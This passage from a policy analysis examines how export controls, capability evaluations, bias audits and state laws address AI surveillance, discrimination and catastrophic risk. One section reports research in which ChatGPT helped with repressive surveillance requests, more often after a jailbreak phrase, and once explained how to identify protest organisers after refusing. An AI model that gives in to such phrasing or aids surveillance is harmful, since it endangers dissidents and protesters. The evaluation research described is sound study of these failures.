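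Wassenaar's guidelines advise against listing components in general commercial use, so its members are unlikely to agree on a listing even without Russia's veto. Enforcement would also be difficult, because a company can run the matching software on its own servers and let a foreign customer log in, so nothing physical crosses a border. Governments disagree about whether the export happens when the company uploads the software, gives the customer access, or lets the customer download it.

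Lack of consensus at Wassenaar is only part of the explanation. In September 2025, the EU's annual update of its control list included, for the first time, items that no international regime had agreed, among them quantum computers, semiconductor technologies and additive manufacturing tools such as industrial 3D printers. All the member states had wanted to list these items, but other Wassenaar members had blocked them. Russia has reportedly used its veto against controls on emerging technologies. The EU can therefore act alone when its own governments agree. They agreed on technologies with obvious military value, but many of them had resisted a control on biometrics during the drafting of the 2021 regulation.

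One member state could still act first by adding items to its national list, as Germany and Spain have done for systems that store communications data. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that other member states may then require licences for the same items. For example, if Germany listed crowd-scanning software, France could apply the German entry to French companies without waiting for the rest of the EU.

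SIPRI suggests relying on companies' human rights checks where export controls do not apply. But the EU's directive on such checks excludes the distribution of a controlled product once a government has authorised its export. A company with a licence can therefore argue that judging the buyer was the government's job.

### What European governments licensed

The 2021 regulation requires the Commission to publish a yearly report on surveillance exports, so that outsiders can see how governments use their discretion. Between November 2024 and February 2026, Human Rights Watch tested how well this works by asking the licensing authorities of all 27 member states for the figures they had sent to the Commission. Seven countries supplied data. Eight authorities, two of them in Belgium, said they had reported no such exports. The others refused or, in France's case, did not answer. Some of Europe's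 largest exporters refused, including Germany, Italy and Spain. The Netherlands also refused, although a Dutch ministry had already put a version of its figures online.

Even when countries replied, their data often did not show which tool went where, because guidelines from January 2024 have governments report the types of technology and the destinations in separate tables. Human Rights Watch could identify Poland's exports to Rwanda in 2023 only because Poland had reported a single kind of tool, telecommunications interception systems, and no refusals. Bulgaria's data showed only that it had licensed intrusion software, interception systems or both for Azerbaijan in 2022.

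Researchers had already documented authorities in one buyer country, Azerbaijan, using such tools against journalists and activists. The government of the other, Rwanda, has used Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program, against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. Bulgaria's economy ministry replied that it does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments, but would not discuss the sales, citing commercial secrecy. Polish officials said they had examined the risk that Rwanda would use the equipment to violate human rights and had found none.

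The Polish answer points to a weakness in the law. Governments must consider the risk of repression, and under common EU rules on arms exports they must refuse a licence if the risk is clear, but each government decides what counts as clear. In reply to Human Rights Watch (2026), the Commission said that member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions on dual-use exports". It defended the separate tables by saying that so few companies sell these tools that fuller figures might identify them. Human Rights Watch objects that the regulation does not require company names and that legislators intended the public to see which technology went where.

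These cases are good evidence that governments license surveillance exports to states with a history of abuse. They do not establish that anyone in Azerbaijan or Rwanda used the licensed equipment against a critic, because the data omit the product and, in Rwanda's case, the user. They also cannot show how common such licences are, because Human Rights Watch picked two countries with well-documented abuses and had no data from the biggest exporters.

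Governments refuse some export licence applications. In the EU totals that Bromley and Maletta collected, member states issued 44 licences for listed surveillance tools in 2019 and refused 81. In 2022 they received 288 applications and refused 37, although only 14 countries supplied data. The totals do not include reasons, so a refusal might reflect concern about human rights or fear that the tools would be used against the exporting country.

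A buyer who cannot get a licence in one country may try another. Bromley and Maletta identified 188 companies in 31 countries that make surveillance tools. Governments that have promised to use export controls against human rights abuses host 68% of these companies. If those governments acted together, they could block exports from most known suppliers. But the count probably misses some companies in China and Russia, and Korzak warns that a company can move its operations to a country with looser rules. SIPRI describes China as a leading supplier of surveillance systems with facial recognition, so listing the technology in Europe would not keep it from every government that wants it.

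### American controls on users, chips and models

American officials can restrict exports by naming the customer, which avoids some of the difficulty of describing the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. In October 2019 it added 28 Chinese organisations, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. BIS cited their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

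BIS later listed eight companies, including Israel's NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, for supplying spyware or other hacking tools. Since 2020 it has also been able to consider human rights when it reviews a licence application for any item on its export list.

However, the Entity List restricts only what a company can buy from the United States, so Hikvision may lose American components and still sell cameras to a police force in Africa or Europe. A listed company may also buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but that November it suspended the change for a year, according to the Federal Register (2025).

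The controls on AI chips target a country's computing power instead. The first rule, in October 2022, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and of items for making semiconductors and supercomputers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) built on it. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also created an entry for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS said the controls were necessary for national security and foreign policy.

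The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials were told not to enforce it, and a formal notice was still to come. The notice took a year and a half, and in the meantime the law firm Pillsbury warned companies that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS also relaxed part of its policy on China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports with case-by-case review.

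BIS finally removed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, including the entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains. The same measure tightened the chip controls. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need one to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies operating there.

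| Measure | What it restricts | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List additions, October 2019 | Exports to 28 Chinese organisations | Repression in Xinjiang |
| Chip rule, October 2022 | Advanced chips for China | Weapons, military use, surveillance and other rights abuses |
| Spyware listings, 2021 and 2023 | Exports to eight companies | Malicious cyber activities |
| Facial recognition proposal, July 2024 | Crowd-scanning systems (no sign of adoption) | Human rights |
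| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Advanced chips worldwide and some model weights | National security and foreign policy |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chips for data centres serving companies from embargoed countries | National security and closing a loophole |

Human rights were among the reasons for several earlier measures. When BIS (2026) announced the latest one, it cited only national security and customers who use foreign data centres to get around existing limits. A short press release can't cover everything officials considered, but the rule's design fits the stated aim. The rule depends on how much computing power a customer gets and where the customer is headquartered, so a Chinese hospital chain and a Chinese surveillance company would face the same limit.

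### How much computing power does surveillance need?

A limit on chips can protect people from surveillance only if the surveillance needs a lot of chips. The threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, that is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 750 chips that each perform 10^15. A data centre can provide that much computing power to Chinese companies before this particular control applies.

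The table estimates how long three kinds of surveillance would take with that much computing power. It assumes, for illustration, that recognising one face takes 20 billion operations. For the written profiles, it assumes that a language model with 100 billion parameters reads a million fragments of text about each person. Such a model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each fragment, so each profile takes about 2 × 10^17 operations.

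| Task | Operations | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the 1.7 million faces London's police scanned in eight months | 3.4 × 10^16 | 0.05 seconds |
| Profiling 10,000 protesters | 2 × 10^21 | 44 minutes |
| Profiling 300 million people | 6 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |

Real systems run well below full speed, and face-scanning software also has to search video with no usable faces. But even if these factors made the first task a thousand times larger, it would take less than a minute. If a city had 100,000 cameras and each captured ten faces a second, matching them all would occupy about 20 of the 750 chips. Phones already recognise their owners' faces without using a data centre.

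Chip limits therefore do almost nothing for people in a scanned crowd or on a police watch list. They could slow a government that wanted a large model to read everything its population wrote, which is closer to the surveillance that people who fear permanent tyranny imagine. Even then the delay may be short, because a model a tenth the size would finish in about three months. Chinese companies also make their own chips.

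BIS could address smaller-scale surveillance by considering who is buying the chips instead of how many. If a secret police force applied to import 20 advanced chips, officials could refuse on human rights grounds as readily as they could refuse 20,000 to a weapons laboratory. But 20 chips are much easier to buy through a middleman than 20,000, and a force that failed to get them could match faces on slower chips that need no licence.

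## Can rights harms be measured as catastrophic ones are?

Export rules can limit chips by speed because engineers agree on how to measure it. Repression and discrimination have no comparable unit, and defenders of a short control list give this as one reason to leave such harms off it. Their argument depends on evaluators being able to measure catastrophic risk well, and recent evaluation results give some reason to doubt that they can.

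The two framings call for different measurements. Dangerous-capability evaluations often measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. Bias audits and impact assessments look instead at the people an organisation uses a system on.

### What AI added for beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five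 tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

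So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect. By a standard calculation, it would have needed roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. Five beginners succeeded without any AI, which might also concern someone worried about catastrophe, although the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials.

AI appears to help much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 beginners who were recruited for written and programming tasks from eight sets of tests. Those with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. An evaluator who relied on written tests would have predicted far more uplift than Hong and colleagues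 found in the laboratory. According to the review, people with some university training in biology may benefit more than beginners because they ask more precise questions. Models have improved much since mid-2025, so the laboratory result is weak evidence about current ones.

Uplift also depends on what researchers compare a model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether an early version of Beam gave a beginner more help planning a biological attack than Kimi K3, another developer's model. The results were not statistically significant, and Reflection used them as one piece of evidence among several. Comparing a new model with an existing one is reasonable if attackers can already use the existing one, but a series of such comparisons could miss a gradual increase. If ten successive models each made success 10% more likely than the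 last, no small trial could reliably detect any single step, but the tenth model would make success about 2.6 times as likely as at the start.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons. A comparable rule for discrimination would require safeguards unless tests could rule out serious bias. Bias is at least as easy to measure as help with biological weapons, so the main obstacle to such a rule is that few developers have accepted that burden of proof.

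### Auditing a model and auditing a hospital

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites two audits among the well-documented cases of AI harming Black people. In the older one, published in *Science* in 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined health-care software that used past spending to score patients' need. They compared the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large hospital and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They calculated that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

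In the more recent audit, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked for hypothetical decisions about the writers, without mentioning race. The models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and to convict them of crimes.

Obermeyer's team had far more data than Hong's, and it measured a system that was already affecting patients. But it needed a hospital's records, which existed only because the hospital had used the software. Hofmann's team could test a model before any employer or court used it. But nobody lost a job in the experiment, and no one can predict from the result how many people would if employers adopted the model. An early audit therefore tends to provide less evidence of actual harm, and a later one may come too late for the people already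 affected.

### A face-matching example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that police scan 100,000 people in a shopping street, ten of whom are on a watch list. The software detects 90% of the people on the list and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else:

10 × 0.90 = 9 correct alerts

99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100 false alerts

About 92% of the alerts are wrong because almost no one in the street is on the list. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that its software clears 99.9% of people who are not on the list.

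Now suppose that 20,000 of the people belong to an ethnic minority for whom the false-match rate is three times as high.

| Group | People scanned | False-match rate | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 20,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| Everyone else | 80,000 | 0.1% | 80 |

The minority makes up 20% of the crowd but accounts for 43% of the false alerts. If the police moved the same cameras to a neighbourhood where the minority was 60% of the crowd, its share would rise to 82% (180 of 220 false alerts), even though the software and its laboratory test results would be the same.

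The length of the watch list also affects the false-match rate, because the software compares each face with every photograph on the list. If a list of 800 names produces a false-match rate of 0.1%, a list of 15,537, the Metropolitan Police's recent average, would produce a rate of about 1.9% with the same settings. In a crowd of 100,000, that would be about 1,900 false alerts. The police could require a closer match before the software raised an alert, but then they would miss more of the people they were looking for.

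The harm also depends on what officers do after an alert, which a test of the software alone doesn't measure. If they check each alert and dismiss 95 of the 100 false ones, they stop five innocent people. If they stop everyone the software flags, they stop all 100 innocent people and may threaten some of them with arrest, as they did Shaun Thompson.

Software that found all ten people on the list without a single false alert would be a great success if they were kidnappers, but if they were peaceful protesters, it would do more harm than an inaccurate version. A bias audit cannot distinguish these cases because it measures errors, and the harm to the protesters comes from police using correct alerts to violate their rights.

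A test of biological uplift also leaves out much of what determines the harm, such as whether a DNA supplier would refuse the order. But the evaluator can reasonably assume the user is malicious, since a single attacker could cause the harm and almost nobody has a good reason to build a bioweapon. An evaluator of face matching cannot assume the same of every police force. Capability tests therefore come closer to settling whether a model needs controls for biological misuse than for face matching, where someone also has to examine who is using the software, and on whom.

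### Do models help with surveillance?

Researchers can test whether a model agrees to help with repression, and some did in 2025 and 2026. Hussain and Vincent found that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plain surveillance requests. When they retried the other 22 with a short jailbreak phrase in front, ChatGPT helped with eight more. In a separate set of 55 requests built around jailbreaks, it helped with 40.

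It helped with six of seven plain requests about physical surveillance infrastructure, such as camera networks, but only four of eleven about disinformation and censorship. It did not always withhold help when it refused. In one reply it declined to assist with suppressing dissidents, then described how an AI system could combine several kinds of data to identify protest organisers.

These judgements seem fairly repeatable. When Hussain and Vincent had two language models grade the same 110 replies, their grades matched the human verdict 84.5% to 95.5% of the time, depending on the model and its instructions. But OpenAI's public website did not disclose which version of its model had written the replies, so nobody can rerun the exact test.

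*SocialHarmBench* (2025) is broader, with 585 requests across 37 subtopics, from historical revisionism to war crimes. Most reasonable people would want a model to refuse them. According to Hussain and Vincent, the benchmark excludes requests that could plausibly be innocent. This makes a score easier to interpret, because every request a model fulfils counts as a failure, but it also leaves out the routine tasks behind a police watch list. Hussain and Vincent included some of these tasks, so it is less clear how many of ChatGPT's 33 answers should have been refusals.

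Researchers have also built a "Dictatorship Eval", which moves from direct authoritarian requests to requests hidden in code. Hussain and Vincent describe its tasks as including mass surveillance and the targeting of individuals. Like the other two tests, it measures how readily models comply rather than how much uplift they provide. A model could comply with every request and still provide little uplift to a secret police force that already had better software.

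A trial modelled on Hong and colleagues' could directly measure how much a model helps analysts profile people. Researchers could ask analysts to profile consenting volunteers from their public posts, randomly give half the analysts a model, and record the hours and mistakes. If the time per profile fell from an hour to six minutes, the same staff could profile ten times as many people. The trial would be cheaper than eight weeks in a laboratory, and a developer could set a threshold for the result.

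### What "Whose Safety?" counted

Academic research could supply the missing tests, but most of it is on other topics. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, controlling untrustworthy AI, or biological risk. None named Black or African-diaspora communities.

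The zero results partly from how Silva and Oduro defined their categories. They limited safety to subjects such as misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, and their rules classed most work on social bias in language models as ethics. They acknowledge this, and they also checked the result without relying on their categories. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. The others included papers showing that filters for toxic language, which are themselves a safety measure, can harm speakers of African American English.

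The coding looks reasonably sound for this purpose. A second language model agreed almost perfectly with the first on which papers named Black communities. One of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and found a few papers that the first model had missed, some of which used phrases such as "dark-skinned patients". The models agreed less well on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to be counted, so the totals of 2,182 and 4,226 are less certain. The coding would miss a paper that discusses race only after the abstract, and a paper may help protect Black people without naming them.

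The figure of 28 needs more caution because it counts only each paper's main topic. It consists of 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 on dangerous-capability evaluations, two on control and one on biological risk. Another 422 papers were mainly about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and 124 were mainly about safeguards. Some of these probably concerned weapons. The count also leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports, where developers publish many of their capability tests.

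The definition chosen also affects the totals. Roytburg and Miller counted robustness and explainability as safety. Silva and Oduro's newer study included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, but its first screening put only 27% of them in that category.

Subject to those limits, the study is awkward for both framings. Catastrophe is the public justification for much AI safety work, yet few conference papers are mainly about measuring it. Among the 4,226 ethics papers, only 67 were mainly about algorithmic or bias audits, and only 27 about surveillance and policing.

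Both fields also collect little evidence from real life. Automated scores appeared in 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers. Studies of people appeared in 1% and 11%, and evidence from deployed systems in under 1% and 5%. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Their counts show that safety researchers rarely discuss racial harm. The reasons cannot be determined from abstracts, but may include training, funding and the ease of running automated tests.

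### What the government institutes test

Governments could also fill the gap, but they have narrowed what their own testing institutes do. The original remit of Britain's AI Safety Institute included bias. In February 2025 the British government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. The government also gave the institute a team to study criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse, so the new remit still covered some rights harms.

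Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but note that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. The featured research on the institute's website includes a study of how conversational AI persuades people, alongside work on hacking. The institute's staff therefore have experience running large experiments on human subjects, which a test of surveillance or discrimination would need.

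The American institute has changed more often. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused it on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A year later a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

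By November 2026 the US centre for AI safety had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

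Outsiders have little chance to check the American tests. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not disclose the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Governments have a good reason to keep parts of a bioweapons test secret, because the questions might help an attacker. Most bias tests don't carry that risk, so a government could publish them in full.

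Bengio and colleagues made a similar change to the international report. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say the report should complement the work of other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel. This division of labour is sensible if the other bodies do the work. In Britain, bias testing now falls mainly to the equality and data protection regulators and to the organisations that use AI. One of those organisations, South Wales Police, was badly prepared for it.

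### Recorded misuse and tested misuse

Records of actual misuse are another way to check whether evaluators are testing the right things. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses data from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. The OECD's monitor recorded about 2,700 of these in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The records include deepfake fraud, impersonation, false content and disputes over automated decisions.

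The increase does not prove that AI became more dangerous at the same rate. Software collects and groups the news stories, so the total also changes with press coverage and the collection method. More people were also using AI, so incidents per user may have risen much less, or even fallen.

Comparisons between kinds of harm are even less reliable. Suppose journalists report one in ten AI frauds but only one in 10,000 biased rejections by hiring software. A database with 1,000 frauds and ten biased rejections would then represent 10,000 actual frauds and 100,000 actual biased rejections. Rejected applicants rarely learn how the software treated everyone else, so they are less likely to notice bias than fraud victims are to notice missing money.

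Developers' threat reports draw on conversations that no journalist could see, but they cover only the developer's own customers, and the developer chooses which cases to publish. OpenAI's report on the protest-monitoring tool was unusually detailed. Hussain and Vincent write that the operators also had ChatGPT draft sales pitches for the tool and analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests.

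The table compares the tests described so far with the recorded misuse.

| Harm | Tests before release | Recorded misuse | Likely gap in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Written tests and some human trials | Limited | Developers may not publish blocked attempts |
| Cyberattack | Extensive | Strong evidence | Victims may hide a breach |
| Fraud and impersonation | Seldom tied to a release threshold | Strong evidence | Small losses may go unreported |
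| Surveillance | A few tests, mostly by outsiders | Individual cases | People may not know that anyone is watching them |
| Discrimination | Occasional audits, rarely tied to a threshold | Disputes over automated decisions | Victims cannot compare their treatment with other people's |

Tests and records match best for cyberattacks, which can also violate rights on a large scale. Hussain and Vincent cite a report that attackers used Anthropic's coding tool to break into Mexican government systems and take data on more than 100 million people. A safety evaluator would classify the same incident as hacking that a privacy regulator would classify as one of the largest data thefts on record.

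There is a great deal of testing for biological attacks but little recorded misuse. The tests are meant to prevent the first case, and successful safeguards would also produce a record with little misuse, so its absence does not make the tests wasteful. However, the argument for them has to rest on capability tests and expert judgement, as the World Internet Conference acknowledges for catastrophic risks in general. The reverse is true of fraud. Bengio and colleagues consider AI-assisted scams and intimate images made without consent well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

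Better records would make most of these harms easier to measure, but few governments collect them. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. For face matching, the police could provide much of this information by publishing, for each deployment, how many alerts were false, how many people officers stopped and which groups those people belonged to. They would still have to estimate who was in the crowd, because the software deletes the faces it does not match.

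## Do the framings compete for attention and allies?

Many people who work on surveillance and discrimination believe that warnings about extinction make it harder to fund better tests and records of these harms, and to persuade legislators to require them. They claim that the warnings make the public care less about present harms, push those harms off legislators' agendas, and divert funding. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, voters can worry about bioweapons and biased hiring at the same time, even though a committee near the end of its session may have time for only one bill.

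### Does fear of extinction reduce concern about bias?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public opinion. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

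Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms.

| Question about immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June |
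|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| How large would their impact be? (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

If warnings about extinction reliably distracted people, these figures would be negative. Only one is, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons, only the first figure, +0.18, was statistically significant, although the drop of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes words the conclusion more cautiously than in the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense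 of present problems.

The experiments cover only part of the dispute about misuse. Hoes and Gilardi describe the existential narrative as one in which AI escapes human control, whereas catastrophe framing of misuse is mostly about people with weapons. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. And people could rate every risk highly, so they could express more concern about one without expressing less about another.

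For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages drawn at random, and the person had to pick the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition. On average, each person saw each message about three times.

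Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last. The gap between the weapons and existential risk messages suggests that a campaign against AI-assisted bioweapons could be more popular than one about extinction. But none of the six themes was surveillance or discrimination, so the test can't show whether rights framing would have done better.

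Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that run or advise public campaigns, including the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State. They want to mobilise people behind AI regulation and designed the test to find messages that would do so. They hope that anger about jobs and chatbots will lead to audits and testing rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, though they admit it might lead only to symbolic measures such as age limits. The method ranks messages against one another, so even the top-ranked message might persuade very few people to sign anything.

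Neither study measured what legislators do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Voters may have little influence over these. Trippenbach and colleagues also describe a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. When voters care more about other issues, officials and organised groups have more freedom to settle an issue among themselves.

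### Who supported the frontier safety bills

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut those models down. Its unusual mix of supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. Google and Meta opposed it. In letters that August, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI told the bill's author that such rules should come from the federal government. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

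The next attempt, SB 53, required less, mainly that developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York then passed the RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

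Security officials have good reason to support such laws. They already try to keep dangerous weapons from terrorists and hostile states, and a bioweapons rule makes AI companies help. It does not restrict the officials' own work, as a surveillance rule might. Some developers can also accept a frontier law fairly easily, because they already run many of the tests it requires and would like their competitors to run them too. Their support tends to depend on what the law requires, as their differing responses to SB 1047 and SB 53 suggest.

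Catastrophe bills have also attracted people who first worked on rights issues. Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored both California bills, began in 2020 by campaigning against a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers at AI developers, which gives labour groups a reason to support it.

### Colorado's two laws on automated decisions

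Colorado legislated against discrimination first. Its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, would have required companies that develop or use AI for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing to assess the risk of discrimination. Before it passed, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress (2024) called the sponsor's concern about civil rights just but urged senators to reject the bill. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents more than 1,000 businesses, also urged them to reject it.

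Some of the bill's natural allies also opposed it or wanted changes. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) records that at a House hearing that May, the state's AFL-CIO, a union federation, opposed the bill. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for amendments, as did insurers, bankers, hospitals and technology companies. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but wanted changes from the start, and legislators postponed its effective date more than once.

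In May 2026 Colorado replaced it with SB 26-189. The table compares the 2024 House hearing with the Senate hearing on the replacement. Information on the Senate hearing comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The House votes come from LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

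| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses in support | 1 | 12 |
| Witnesses asking for amendments | 11 | 10 |
| Witnesses opposed | 4 | 0 |
| Neutral witnesses | 1 | 1 |
| Final House vote on the bill | 41 to 22 | 57 to 6 |

The comparison is imperfect because the hearings were in different chambers, and a small campaign group takes up as much space on a witness list as a federation with thousands of members. Even so, the change is large. In 2026 the ACLU, disability groups, a teachers' union, hospitals and the Colorado Technology Association all supported the same bill. The record lists the Colorado Chamber of Commerce as asking for amendments, but its president spoke warmly of the bill, and Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026) counts the chamber among the supporters.

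Supporters of the new bill got this agreement partly by giving up the old law's strongest requirement. The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026) explains that a working group, meeting in private, replaced the risk assessments with transparency requirements. Under the new law, a company that uses software to help decide on a loan application must tell the applicant. If it refuses the loan, it must explain the software's role within 30 days, and the applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before taking it to court. Applicants get no new right to sue, but they can still sue for discrimination under existing law.

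Labour groups thought this was too little. The AFL-CIO told senators that workers would have less protection without risk analyses and annual reports, and a communications workers' union wanted to remove the 60-day grace period. Colorado Newsline's *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year* (2026) says that labour organisations saw the 2024 law as an important consumer protection. This seems to conflict with the AFL-CIO's opposition at the 2024 hearing, unless it wanted a stronger bill then too. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told colleagues that he was "not happy with the end-all product" but called it a start.

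Rights framing appeals to civil-liberties, labour and consumer groups because their members apply for the jobs and loans at issue. It also creates many more opponents. A frontier safety law may affect fewer than ten companies, some of which support it, while a discrimination law affects every employer, bank, hospital and school that uses the software. Most of these have a trade association. Their opposition probably explains the loss of Colorado's risk assessments better than any competition from catastrophic risk. Accounts of the two-year fight attribute the loss to the law's burden on businesses, and business leaders also blamed the 2024 law for the software company Palantir's departure from the state.

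Surveillance bills did worse in Colorado in the same session. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, legislators considered three bills to limit police access to data that could identify people, including location records from number-plate cameras. They postponed all three indefinitely, which in Colorado means the bills failed. The agreement between the ACLU and business on automated decisions therefore did not extend to the police. "Rights" laws can have quite different opponents, since a bank can accept a duty to explain a refusal, while a police force may see a limit on camera records as a limit on its investigations.

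### Where state laws stood at the end of 2026

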